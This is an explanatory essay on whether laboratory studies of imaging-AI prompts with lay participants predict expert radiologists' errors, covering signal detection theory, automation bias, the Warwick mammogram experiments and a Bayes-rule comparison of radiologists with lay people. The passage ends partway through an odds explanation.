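# Do Laboratory Studies of AI Decision Support with Lay Participants Apply to Expert Clinicians?

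## Lay participants, radiologists and imaging AI

Imaging AI analyses medical images and gives a clinician a mark, score, category, priority or draft report. Its value depends partly on how people respond to it, and many experiments on that response use people with no clinical training. In one set of experiments, university students searched mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for a cancer that the researchers had pasted into some of them, while a computer message, which was sometimes wrong, indicated whether a cancer was there. The researchers used the students' errors to suggest which kind of message to try in breast screening.

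Those students were lay participants, people without clinical training who take part in an experiment, often after a few minutes of practice. The advice concerns readers, the people who interpret images of actual patients. Anyone who buys, regulates or uses imaging AI has to judge how well students' mistakes predict radiologists' mistakes.

### What a radiologist does with a case

A breast screening case contains several images. At Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, in England, the protocol is two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. *Breast screening* (2024), the guidance for mammogram readers in England's National Health Service (NHS), recommends that readers also have the woman's earlier mammograms from the same service and a record of any symptoms. Two people read every case, and each decides whether the woman can return to routine screening or needs further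 tests (a recall). If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel can decide. Some readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in imaging, and others are radiographers with advanced training. All must report at least 5,000 cases a year, and each year they compare their recall and detection figures with their colleagues'.

Outside screening, a radiologist usually writes a report that describes what the images show and relates this to the patient's history and the referring doctor's question.

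Software can enter this work at several points, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, describes:

- **Marking.** The software marks suspicious areas. This is computer-aided detection, or CAD, a name that usually refers to the generation of software before deep learning. A mark or message that something may be abnormal is a prompt.
- **Scoring.** The software rates how likely a lesion or a whole case is to be cancer.
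- **Sorting the worklist.** The software moves urgent cases up the queue. In one clinical deployment this cut the mean time to a report, for scans that showed a blood clot in the lung, from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.
- **Acting as a reader.** In one arrangement the software replaces the second human reader whenever it agrees with the first, and a person looks at the rest. In another, two humans read as usual and the software checks the cases that they were about to clear.
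- **Drafting the report.** Models that process images and text together write a first version for the radiologist to correct.

A student who sees a message on the screen is in roughly the same position as a radiologist who sees a software prompt. The experiment is much less relevant to a service where the reader never sees the software's result, which only determines who else looks at the case.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

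MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, compared mammogram reading with and without AI. The table gives approximate counts per 10,000 women in the group without AI, calculated from the rates that Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| No recall | 18 | 9,782 | 9,800 |
| Total | 68 | 9,932 | 10,000 |

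Five measures come out of these counts:

- Prevalence, the share of cases in which the disease is present: 68 of 10,000, or 0.7%.
- Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers call positive: 50 of 68, or 74%.
- Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers call negative: 9,782 of 9,932, or 98.5%.
- Recall rate, the share of all women whom readers call back: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer: 50 of 200, or 25%.

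The count of 18 missed cancers is the hardest of these numbers to get, because screening programmes have to wait for missed cancers to be diagnosed. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*, an analysis of Taiwan's programme, counts a negative mammogram as a miss if the woman receives a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. One advantage of laboratory studies is that a researcher who pasted the cancer into the image knows about every miss immediately.

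Positive predictive value changes with prevalence even when the readers' sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If one image in ten showed cancer, 84% of positive calls would be correct instead of 25%. Researchers often use enriched test sets like this, with far more disease or far more AI errors than a clinic would see. For comparison, NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9 in every 1,000.

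### Signal detection theory

In signal detection theory, every image causes the reader some degree of suspicion. Images with cancer cause more on average, but some cancers look harmless and some healthy tissue looks alarming. The reader therefore needs a threshold, called the criterion, and calls any image above it positive. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how well the reader tells the two groups apart and where the reader sets the criterion, and the theory measures these separately. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies it to family doctors deciding whether to refer a patient for possible cancer. A doctor who raises the criterion refers fewer patients, both those who need referral and those who do not.

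The theory has one number for each. The hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reader with a d' of 0 cannot tell diseased images from healthy ones. A reader with a positive c is reluctant to call an image diseased, and a reader with a negative c does so readily.

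In the table above, the hit rate is 0.735 and the false-alarm rate is 0.015. That gives a d' of 0.63 + 2.17 = 2.80 and a c of −½(0.63 − 2.17) = 0.77. These readers discriminate well and are reluctant to call cancer, which is understandable when more than 99 women in 100 are healthy. If they kept the same d' and lowered c to 0.5, they would find about 55 of the 68 cancers instead of 50, but would recall about 285 healthy women instead of 150.

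In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (Pillong, Walzer and colleagues, 2026), six examiners judged 149 growths in a salivary gland and differed in both discrimination and criterion. A change in the hit rate alone cannot show whether discrimination or criterion has changed. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about attention research, and adds that the two can't be separated when false alarms are already close to zero.

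A prompt from imaging AI may help people see the difference between cancer and healthy tissue, or it may only make them readier to say "cancer". Students and clinicians also seem more likely to differ in this readiness, their criterion, than in their ability to see the difference, because a student faces no consequences for a false alarm, while an NHS reader who recalls too many women will see this in the annual figures.

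Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that psychologists typically use "sensitivity" to mean d', while doctors use it to mean the hit rate. A psychologist can therefore report that a prompt left sensitivity unchanged even though people missed more cancers.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to be reassured by the lack of a warning, when other available evidence suggests otherwise. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias takes the form of omission errors, in which a person misses what the software missed, and commission errors, in which a person accepts what the software wrongly marked.

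An early demonstration of automation bias used students in a cockpit task. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes how 80 undergraduates followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. Yet students with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly overall, 88.67 against 83.68. Automation bias can therefore occur alongside a net benefit.

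Skitka's omission result is convincing because the study included a group without the aid. Without that group, readers couldn't tell whether the six events were simply hard to notice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* has the same kind of control. Compared with no alert software, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%.

Omission errors are subtler, because the person has no advice to question. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, argues that the more clinicians trust a system, the more reassured they are when it gives no alert. Some of that reassurance is justified, because if software catches most cancers, an unmarked image is less likely to contain one. It becomes automation bias when the reader gives the image less attention than it needs. The term also appears in the EU's AI Act, which, according to the European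 Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of this tendency.

People also ignore correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, the examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the software. An experiment on students may therefore overestimate how often experts follow wrong advice and underestimate how often they ignore correct advice.

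### Kinds of evidence, and why researchers use lay participants

Studies of people using imaging AI differ in how close they come to clinical practice. Lay experiments are the furthest from it, followed by expert experiments, in which clinicians do a similar controlled task. In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same set of past cases, usually with and without AI. Manufacturers use these studies to seek clearance to sell their products. The cases are real, but the decisions don't affect patients' care, and the mix of cases can be unusual. In one academic reader study described in the 2026 radiology review, half of the 120 chest X-rays contained malignant nodules. Trials make the comparison on patients as they arrive, as MASAI did with more than 105,000 women. Routine data come from the ordinary work of clinics.

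Evidence closer to clinical practice is not necessarily stronger. Clinics that adopt AI may differ from others in their staff or patients, and routine data alone often cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the software. A lay experiment can control nearly all other conditions, but its participants are not clinicians. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as no more than a "signal" and reserves "demonstrated" for claims supported by a randomised or prospective study with a proper comparison. Even then, the label applies only to the setting studied.

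The case for lay participants is largely practical. Radiologists are scarce and busy, and Wolfe observes that they do not volunteer for ten dollars an hour or for course credit. Rare targets make the shortage worse, because showing people 40 images with a target when only 2% of images have one takes 2,000 images. Wolfe's non-experts completed that many trials, but a radiologist might take months to read as many cases. Lay participants also let researchers try designs that no hospital would use untested. The student mammogram experiments compared four versions of the computer message, using about 150 people for half an hour each. Wolfe also suggests using novices to work out how best to scroll through a stack of scan images, and then running a study of manageable length with clinicians.

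### Transfer of direction, size and ranking

That plan saves effort only if the novices' results carry over to clinicians, and a result can carry over in three respects:

- **Direction:** the effect has the same sign in both groups. Non-experts miss more targets when targets are rare, and so do radiologists.
- **Size:** the effect has the same magnitude. If a missing prompt adds 20 percentage points to students' misses, it adds about 20 to radiologists' misses.
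- **Ranking:** better and worse designs come in the same order. If students miss fewer cancers with message A than with message B, radiologists do too.

A result can carry over from students to radiologists in direction, size or ranking, and none of these guarantees the others. Suppose a failure of design A adds 10 points to students' misses and a failure of design B adds 15, while for radiologists the figures are 4 and 2. Both failures still increase misses, but by much less, and the order is reversed. If the radiologists' figures were 2 and 4 instead, the sizes would still differ but the ranking would hold. That would be enough for a hospital choosing between the two displays, but not for a screening service estimating how many cancers its readers will miss.

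## Stating exactly what the lay-participant study found

The student mammogram experiments come from a psychology laboratory at the University of Warwick. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) compare four computer messages and conclude that students missed fewer cancers with a definite message that appeared only on suspicious images than with the other three. Every student worked with the software, so this does not mean that students missed fewer cancers than they would have without it, although a hospital could easily read it that way.

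To check whether a finding holds for radiologists, we need to know who took part in the original study, what they did, which conditions the researchers compared and how large the difference was. The Warwick experiments produced several findings to check, some much better supported than others.

### The basic experiment

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, took normal mammograms from a research database and pasted a mass into some of them. Participants saw one image at a time and pressed a key to say whether it contained a mass. The researchers simulated the software. Its prompt was a red box on the image, and they decided in advance where each box would go and whether it would be right.

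Each of the five experiments had 24 participants. In the first, they looked for one specific cancer without software. They missed 0.7% of cancers when half the images contained one, and 10.2% when only 2% did. A new group then did the same task with the software. At 2% prevalence, 100 of their 5,000 images contained a cancer. The software drew a box around the cancer in 60 of these, drew one in the wrong place in 20, and drew none in the other 20. Two further groups, one without software and one with it, searched for any of four cancerous and four benign masses, which is closer to what a radiologist does.

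| Cancers missed at 2% prevalence | One specific cancer | Several kinds of mass |
|---|---|---|
| No software (separate group) | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Software in use, but no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |

### The choice of baseline

The Warwick researchers call their main finding the over-reliance effect, a rise in errors when a prompt is wrong or missing. The size of the rise depends on the baseline. In the first column, participants missed 25.8% of the cancers that had no box, which is 20 percentage points more than when the box was correct and 16 points more than in the group without software. In the second column, the error rate is 13 points higher than when the box was correct and 4 points lower than in the group without software.

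Comparing prompted with unprompted cancers mixes the help from a correct prompt with the harm from a missing one, so showing harm requires a comparison with unaided reading. Suppose people miss 20% of cancers unaided, and correct prompts cut this to 3%. If they search images without prompts exactly as well as before, their miss rate will still be 17 percentage points higher for unprompted cancers than for prompted ones, even though the software has done no harm.

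Kunar and colleagues made that comparison for the single cancer and found a statistically significant difference. They report no such test for the several kinds of mass. They write in their discussion that missing boxes and misplaced boxes both led to more misses than working without software, but the 16.3% and 20.0% in the second column don't fit this claim. The figures at 50% prevalence do fit, with 13.5% missed when there was no box and 8.5% without software.

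In the search for several kinds of mass at 2% prevalence, the group with software also raised more false alarms. The group without software reported a mass on 13.1% of healthy images, while the group with software did so on 32.2% of healthy images that had no box and 47.0% of those with one. This lower criterion for reporting a mass would by itself reduce misses. d' calculated from the group averages was about 1.96 without software and 1.44 with software on the images with no box. So the software group probably told unmarked cancers from healthy tissue less well, even though it missed slightly fewer of them.

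A screening service deciding whether to use the software needs the results over all cases. Weighted by the 60, 20 and 20 cancers, the table gives an overall miss rate of 11.5% with the software and 10.2% without it when participants searched for the single cancer. In the harder search, for several kinds of mass, the software halved the miss rate from 20.0% to 9.9%, while false alarms rose from 13% to about 36%. A summary that mentioned only over-reliance would omit both of these changes.

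Even these comparisons are between different groups of people. At low prevalence, the groups with software judged 5,000 images over five sessions, while the groups without it judged 1,000, so some of the extra errors may come from boredom.

### Changing the timing of the prompt

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested whether the computer's box does less harm if people search the image before seeing it. Each of the two experiments had 20 participants, and 10% of the images contained a cancer. Every participant worked both ways, so the study compared the same people with and without searching first.

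In the first experiment, the box either appeared with the image or was available on request after an initial decision. When the box was optional, participants requested it on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when it appeared with the image (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). In the second experiment, the box appeared either with the image or automatically after the initial decision. Participants missed fewer cancers when it appeared after their decision (21% against 29%), and false alarms did not differ significantly.

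In the second experiment, people did better with a later prompt than with an immediate one, but this result depends on how often the software is wrong. The later prompt helped when the box was in the wrong place. When the box was correct, people missed more cancers with the later prompt (11%) than with the immediate one (6%). A hospital with more accurate software therefore could not assume that the later prompt would be better.

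The first experiment also shows a problem with the sizes of these effects. Kunar discarded 13.9% of the responses because they came within a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to have searched a mammogram. Before the second experiment, Kunar encouraged participants to take their time, and outliers of all kinds fell to 1.1%. The error rate of people who sometimes press a key without looking is a poor estimate of anyone else's, but a comparison of two displays may still be valid if careless responses affect both equally.

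### Warnings about the software

In 2023 the Warwick laboratory reported three experiments on warnings, with 40 participants in each. In the first, half read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that an incorrect box was likely to make them miss a cancer. Errors did not differ between the groups.

The researchers then made both messages stronger. One group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, while the other read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. When half the images contained a cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a box marked healthy tissue. When 10% of the images contained a cancer, the warned group had fewer false alarms but did not miss fewer cancers.

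The study therefore does not show that a strong warning reduces over-reliance in general. At the prevalence closer to that of screening, the warning did not reduce misses. Even at 50% prevalence, it made no difference to cancers that the software had left unmarked, which are the ones a reassured reader is most likely to miss. The evidence that it reduced misses at 50% prevalence was also weak, since the data were only about twice as likely if the warning had an effect as if it had none.

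No group received neutral instructions, so the experiments measured the difference between the effects of a warning and an encouragement. Part of that difference may come from the encouraged group relying on the boxes more than they otherwise would have.

### Graded marks

A yes/no mark doesn't show how confident the software is. In three experiments with 12 to 15 people each, other researchers tested whether graded marks work better. They used six clusters of coloured dots instead of mammograms, and the target was a cluster with more red in it. The simulated software had information about each cluster that was independent of the colour. It either drew a ring around clusters above a threshold, or coloured every ring according to how likely the cluster was to be a target.

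The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a display with a target gets a higher suspicion rating than a display without one. Graded marks did better than yes/no marks in all three experiments, but the advantage was small, and in the second experiment it was not statistically significant compared with the stricter of two yes/no settings. Grading only the marks above the threshold also beat yes/no marks, which matters in practice because a radiologist would not want a rating on every patch of tissue.

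This is a claim about ranking, and there is reason to expect it to hold beyond coloured dots. A graded mark contains more information than a yes/no mark, and in the researchers' computer simulation, any observer who added the software's signal to their own did better with the graded version. This reasoning applies to any observer who combines the two signals in this way, but a radiologist with strong views about the software may not.

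### Stand-in tasks

The coloured-dot task is an extreme example of a stand-in task, which researchers use when the task they care about is too difficult or expensive to study directly. Stand-in tasks are common in research with crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. In 2020 Buçinca and colleagues warned that these tasks can be misleading. They studied software that explains its advice, and compared a stand-in task, predicting what the software would decide, with the real task of making a decision with its help. Results on the stand-in task did not predict results on the real one.

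The Warwick experiments replace the task as well as the people, and each substitution needs its own check. Kunar and colleagues provide a small check of the task. The participants who searched mammograms without software also searched for a letter T among letter Ls. They missed 15.4% of the Ts when half the displays contained one and 32.1% when 2% did. Misses also rose for mammograms when targets were rarer, but whether the effect was the same size depends on how it is measured. The increase was 17 percentage points for letters and 10 for mammograms, a difference that was not significant. In relative terms, misses doubled for letters and rose about fifteenfold for mammograms.

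Which marking design works better can depend on the task. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) tracked people's eyes during an artificial search modelled on breast screening. Yes/no marks made people more likely to miss targets that the software had left unmarked, especially when targets were rare. Interactive marks, which appeared only when the person asked about a location, did not have this effect. Drew and colleagues suggest that interactive marks may be the better design for rare targets. In the mammogram task, however, Kunar (2022) found that optional prompts led to more misses than automatic ones.

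These results conflict less than they seem to. As Kunar points out, the 2020 study compared each kind of mark with unaided search, not with the other kind. People given interactive marks could do no worse than people searching unaided and still find fewer cancers than people shown automatic marks, because they don't look at the interactive ones. The 2020 participants also earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to ask for the marks more often. The claim that interactive marks are better therefore means something different in each study, and a hospital would need to know whether its radiologists would ask for the marks at all.

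### The 2024 study of messages

Patterson and Kunar replaced the box with a message beside the mammogram. A box draws the eye and covers part of the breast tissue, so they thought a message might reduce over-reliance. The earlier work on warnings suggested that people search more thoroughly when they doubt the software, and a tentatively worded message might have the same effect.

They ran four experiments with 36 to 39 students each, 152 in all. The students practised on 20 images and had to get 70% right before they could continue, with up to four more attempts. They then judged 300 images. The software was right on 67% of them:

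| | Recall message | No recall message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| No cancer | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Total | 110 | 190 | 300 |

In two experiments, the software showed a message only for suspicious images, which was "Cancer Present" in one experiment and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, it showed a message for every image, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" in one experiment and either "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other.

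In the four experiments combined, students missed more cancers on images without a recall message and raised more false alarms on images with one. The difference in misses was larger when every image had a message, and larger when the wording was "present" rather than "likely". Students missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images. False alarms, recall rate and positive predictive value did not differ significantly among the four designs.

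The message mainly changed the students' criterion. They were much more willing to report a cancer after a recall message, while d' did not differ significantly overall. Some of this shift was reasonable, because an image with a recall message had an 18% chance of containing a cancer (20 of 110), compared with 5% for an image without one (10 of 190). The study cannot show how far the shift exceeded what this difference justified.

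The study also has no unaided baseline. Patterson and Kunar acknowledge this for the two experiments in which every image had a message. In the other two, many images had no message, but the students knew that the software was running, so the absence of a message was also information. Therefore, unlike Skitka's cockpit study, this one cannot rule out that the ten unprompted cancers were harder to see. This explanation is weaker for differences among the four experiments, because all four used the same mammograms. But those comparisons are between different groups of students, and each student saw only ten unprompted cancers, so a single miss changed that student's rate by ten percentage points.

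In the condition that showed "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images only, students missed more cancers when the message appeared than when it didn't, the opposite of the intended effect. Patterson and Kunar considered whether the hesitant wording had made students dismiss the software, but the same wording produced no such reversal when every image had a message, and they have no explanation for the result.

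This group's reversed result matters for more than one experiment. The comparison between messages on some images and messages on all images averages this group with the "Cancer Present" group, so the reversal makes over-reliance look smaller when only some images have messages. It also makes over-reliance look smaller for "likely" than for "present". If the reversal was a fluke, both differences are overstated.

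### A claim sheet for the 2024 study

The sheet below sets out the study so that readers can compare it with evidence on radiologists. Patterson and Kunar predict that the benefit of their best design would carry over to breast screening, partly because they think all humans search in similar ways, but they recommend clinical testing rather than immediate use.

| Item | Entry for the 2024 study |
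|---|---|
| Participants and task | 152 students with brief training; one mammogram at a time; 10% prevalence; simulated software, right on 67% of images |
| Direction: misses | More misses without a recall message than with one, across the four experiments combined; the reverse with "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images only |
| Direction: false alarms | More false alarms with a recall message than without one, with no significant difference among designs |
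| Size | The recall message accounted for about 11% of the variation in misses and 28% in false alarms, after allowing for other factors. These are not percentage points and do not predict how many cancers a radiologist would miss. |
| Ranking | "Cancer Present" on suspicious images only gave the fewest misses overall. No design was significantly better on false alarms, recall rate or positive predictive value. |
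| Baseline | Images with a recall message against images without one, all with the software in use. No unaided reading, so no estimate of whether the software helped or harmed overall. |
| Limits the authors state | Students could not control the display or consult earlier mammograms; cancer was far more common than in screening; two experiments lacked a condition without messages; experienced radiologists may rely on software less; the benefit still needs testing with medical readers |

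## Comparing lay participants and clinicians on the same task

Like Patterson and Kunar, other researchers who study visual search think that lay people and radiologists search in similar ways. Written out in full, the argument for expecting the same errors from both is:

1. Radiologists and lay people search images with the same visual attention system.
2. People make more errors when a prompt is wrong or missing because of how this system works.
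3. Radiologists will therefore also make more errors when a prompt is wrong or missing.

The argument is easier to judge one step at a time because the evidence is much better for the first step than for the second.

### Do radiologists search with the same system?

*Visual search from lab to clinic and back* (Wolfe, 2014) argues that medical training does not remove the limits of human visual search, so experts, like everyone else, can attend to only one or a few items at a time. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) likewise argues that finding a horizontal line among vertical ones relies on the same mechanisms as finding cancer in a mammogram.

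*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes two tests of whether training makes radiologists better at searching in general. In one, radiologists were no better than lay people at finding Waldo in the children's picture books. In the other, radiologists at every level of experience did equally well at finding hospitals on maps and at finding an odd shape among similar ones.

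In some studies, however, radiologists outperform novices even on non-medical images. Hussain (2020), in *An expert advantage in detecting unfamiliar visual signals in noise*, asked radiologists and novices to detect patterns that looked nothing like medical images. The radiologists did better in every condition and kept their lead after both groups had improved with practice. A conference paper on this kind of task, *An expert advantage on detection of unfamiliar patterns before and after practice*, had ten radiologists and forty novices. But *Radiologist experience effects on contrast detection* reports that experience did not affect how well people detected contrast. Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from training, since people who are good at seeing faint patterns may be more likely to become radiologists. Radiologists could also be better at seeing faint patterns and still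 have the same limits on attention as novices.

The best-known evidence for those shared limits comes from an experiment in which Drew, Vo and Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla into a CT scan of the lungs and asked radiologists to look for signs of cancer. *How did I miss that?* (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017) reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists did not mention the gorilla. Failing to notice something in plain view while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness, and expertise seems to offer little protection from it. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants from various fields. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, but the uncertainty is large enough that experts could be somewhat worse than novices or much better. *The invisible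 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) found that fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, probably because the analysts had learned to ignore irrelevant detail.

Wolfe and colleagues point out, however, that radiologists look for cancers, not gorillas, and that the effect disappears when people know a gorilla might appear. They therefore had lay people search for three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and for anything in three categories, such as furniture. Although the participants knew about all six targets, they missed 27% of the objects defined by category and only 9% of the specific ones. This is closer to the problem of a radiologist who checks for pneumonia and misses a tumour, but the participants were not radiologists. The gorilla study is good evidence that radiologists have the same limits on attention as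 everyone else, but neither experiment involved software, so neither provides evidence about how radiologists respond to prompts.

### Does over-reliance come from attention?

A prompt can change where people look, how long they look, and how much evidence they need before they report a cancer (their criterion). The first two depend on attention. A red box on a mammogram probably affects all three. A message beside the image does not mark a location, and in the 2024 study it mainly changed the students' criterion, which may well differ from a radiologist's. This makes the second step of the argument doubtful for studies that use a message, which are the studies it is supposed to support.

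Even an effect that arises in attention may not appear in both groups. Some effects do appear in both. For example, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, confirmed in a working clinic that expert mammogram readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Williams and Drew, however, describe a study of people scrolling through CT scans, in which a lung nodule can be harder to notice early on because many blood vessels appear at the same time. The nodule's position affected novices' performance but not experts'.

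An effect can also appear in clinicians but not in lay participants. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, participants saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, and some contained a nodule that was irrelevant to the task. The nodule drew the attention of radiologists to its location, but not that of people without radiological training. When the task was to detect nodules, radiologists found 64% of them and the untrained participants found 49%.

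Two people whose attention works the same way can still look at different things because they have learned to look for different things, so training can remove an attention effect or produce one.

### What training changes

Radiologists look in different places from novices. According to Waite and colleagues, experts' eyes generally reach an abnormality sooner and with fewer stops. Novices spend more time on prominent but irrelevant structures, such as the heart when they are looking for a lung nodule. In a study of brain scans that Williams and Drew describe, a map of the most conspicuous areas closely predicted where novices would look. Experts spent longer than novices on areas that were medically important but inconspicuous. When the important areas were also conspicuous, the two groups looked at the same places.

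A bright red box added to a mammogram by software is very conspicuous, so it might draw a student's eyes away from the rest of the image more than a radiologist's. If so, a misplaced box would harm radiologists' readings less than students'. This is only a prediction, because the eye-tracking studies did not include boxes.

Radiologists also form an impression of the whole image almost at once. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tested 34 expert radiologists on mammograms, including apparently normal ones from women who developed cancer two to three years later. Experts can identify abnormal mammograms at better than chance levels even before any lesion is visible. A radiologist with this ability has some evidence before the software shows anything, and should be less reassured when it marks nothing.

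*Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* is one of several studies suggesting that novices can learn part of this ability by practising sorting images, without medical teaching or years of clinical work. Researchers who want lay participants to resemble radiologists could therefore train them for longer, although this would take up some of the time and money saved by using lay participants.

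A third difference is that clinicians know more about how much healthy tissue varies. In *Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces*, experienced radiologists were better than trainees at telling normal from abnormal mammograms, but the advantage disappeared when the mammograms were upside down. The two groups were equally good at recognising abnormal mammograms, so the experienced radiologists' higher d' must have come from raising fewer false alarms on normal ones. The students in the 2024 experiments had only brief practice, so they had little basis for knowing which odd-looking patches were harmless and little reason to overrule the software when it classified one as cancer.

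These advantages matter less when the target is easy to see. Waite and colleagues cite a CT study in which senior radiologists and advanced trainees found more faint lesions than junior trainees did, but all groups did about equally well on lesions that stood out. Laboratory studies with lay participants need targets that stand out. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, for instance, used pasted-in cancers that people without medical knowledge could recognise once they looked at them. If radiologists behaved like students on this test, it might be because the test gave them little chance to use their training.

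### Radiologists and lay people without the image

The closest direct comparison of the two groups avoids this problem by showing no images. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gave 28 radiologists and 25 lay people the same task. A screen showed them how common breast cancer was in a group of women, the hit rate and false-alarm rate of an imaginary CAD system, and whether the system had called one woman's mammogram positive or negative. Participants then used a slider to estimate the chance that she had cancer.

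The radiologists were volunteers at a conference who could spare only a few minutes, so each answered 20 questions. Only three specialised in mammography, and the others were trainees or worked in other branches of radiology. The lay participants were 18 to 32 years old and each gave 80 estimates.

Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. If p is the prevalence, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then after a positive verdict

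P(cancer | positive) = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

In one version of the question, 0.5% of women had cancer (p = 0.005), and the system flagged 95% of women with cancer (h = 0.95) and 5% of women without it (f = 0.05). Among 10,000 women, it would flag on average 47.5 of the 50 with cancer and 497.5 of the 9,950 without it. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer is therefore 47.5 out of 545, or 8.7%.

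After a negative verdict, the women with cancer are the ones that the system missed, who make up p(1 − h) of the whole group. The healthy women with a negative verdict make up (1 − p)(1 − f). So

P(cancer | negative) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With the same numbers, 2.5 of the 9,455 women with a negative verdict have cancer. That is 0.026%, or about 1 in 3,800.

The paper's formula for a negative verdict is meant to give the chance that the woman does not have cancer, but it mistakenly divides by the share of women with a positive verdict instead of the share with a negative one. In this example the result is 17.3, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. If Branch and colleagues had used it in their analysis, some overestimates would have exceeded 1,600 percentage points, but the largest they report is 100.

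Radiologists overestimated the probability of cancer by an average of 30 percentage points, and lay people by 37. Individual answers varied widely in both groups. Both groups overestimated more after a positive verdict from the system than after a negative one, and neither was reliably right even when the answer needed no arithmetic. For example, if the system has a hit rate of 100%, a woman with a negative verdict cannot have cancer, but radiologists still gave estimates above zero.

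Both groups accounted for the false-alarm rate only when the verdict was positive. Branch and colleagues present this as a newly discovered error. It is fairly harmless, because the correct answer after a negative verdict was at most 5% in every version of the question.

On this task, lay people and radiologists erred in the same direction, and lay people's average error was about a quarter larger. The difference between the groups did not vary significantly between versions of the question. This suggests that ranking the versions by size of error would give the same order in both groups, although a test with so few answers per radiologist could easily have missed some differences.

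Prevalence had a statistically significant effect on lay people's estimates but not on radiologists'. The lay participants gave 2,000 estimates and the radiologists gave 560, so an effect of the same size would have been easier to detect in the lay group. The result therefore does not have to mean that lay people understood prevalence better, which would be surprising.

Only the lay participants decided whether to recall women for more tests. They recalled 83% of women after a positive verdict and 38% after a negative one, including many who could not have had cancer. Their decisions closely followed their estimates of the chance of cancer. Branch and colleagues think the same may be true of radiologists, but this remains a hypothesis. Screening readers routinely decide whom to recall but rarely have to state a probability, so a radiologist who is bad at the slider task may still make sensible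 recall decisions.

### What leaving out the image removes

Branch and colleagues deliberately left out the mammogram so that they could separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of what each person saw in the image. But this also removed from the task nearly everything radiologists are trained to do.

The effect of this is easier to see with odds, which are the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is in women with cancer than in women without it. For someone who looks at the image and also sees the software's verdict,

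final odds = odds from prevalence × software's ratio × reader's own ratio

This assumes that the software and the reader make their mistakes independently. In the example above, prevalence gives odds of cancer of 1 to 199, and a positive result from the software has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Without an image, the reader's own ratio is 1, so the chance of cancer after a positive result is 8.7% for every reader.

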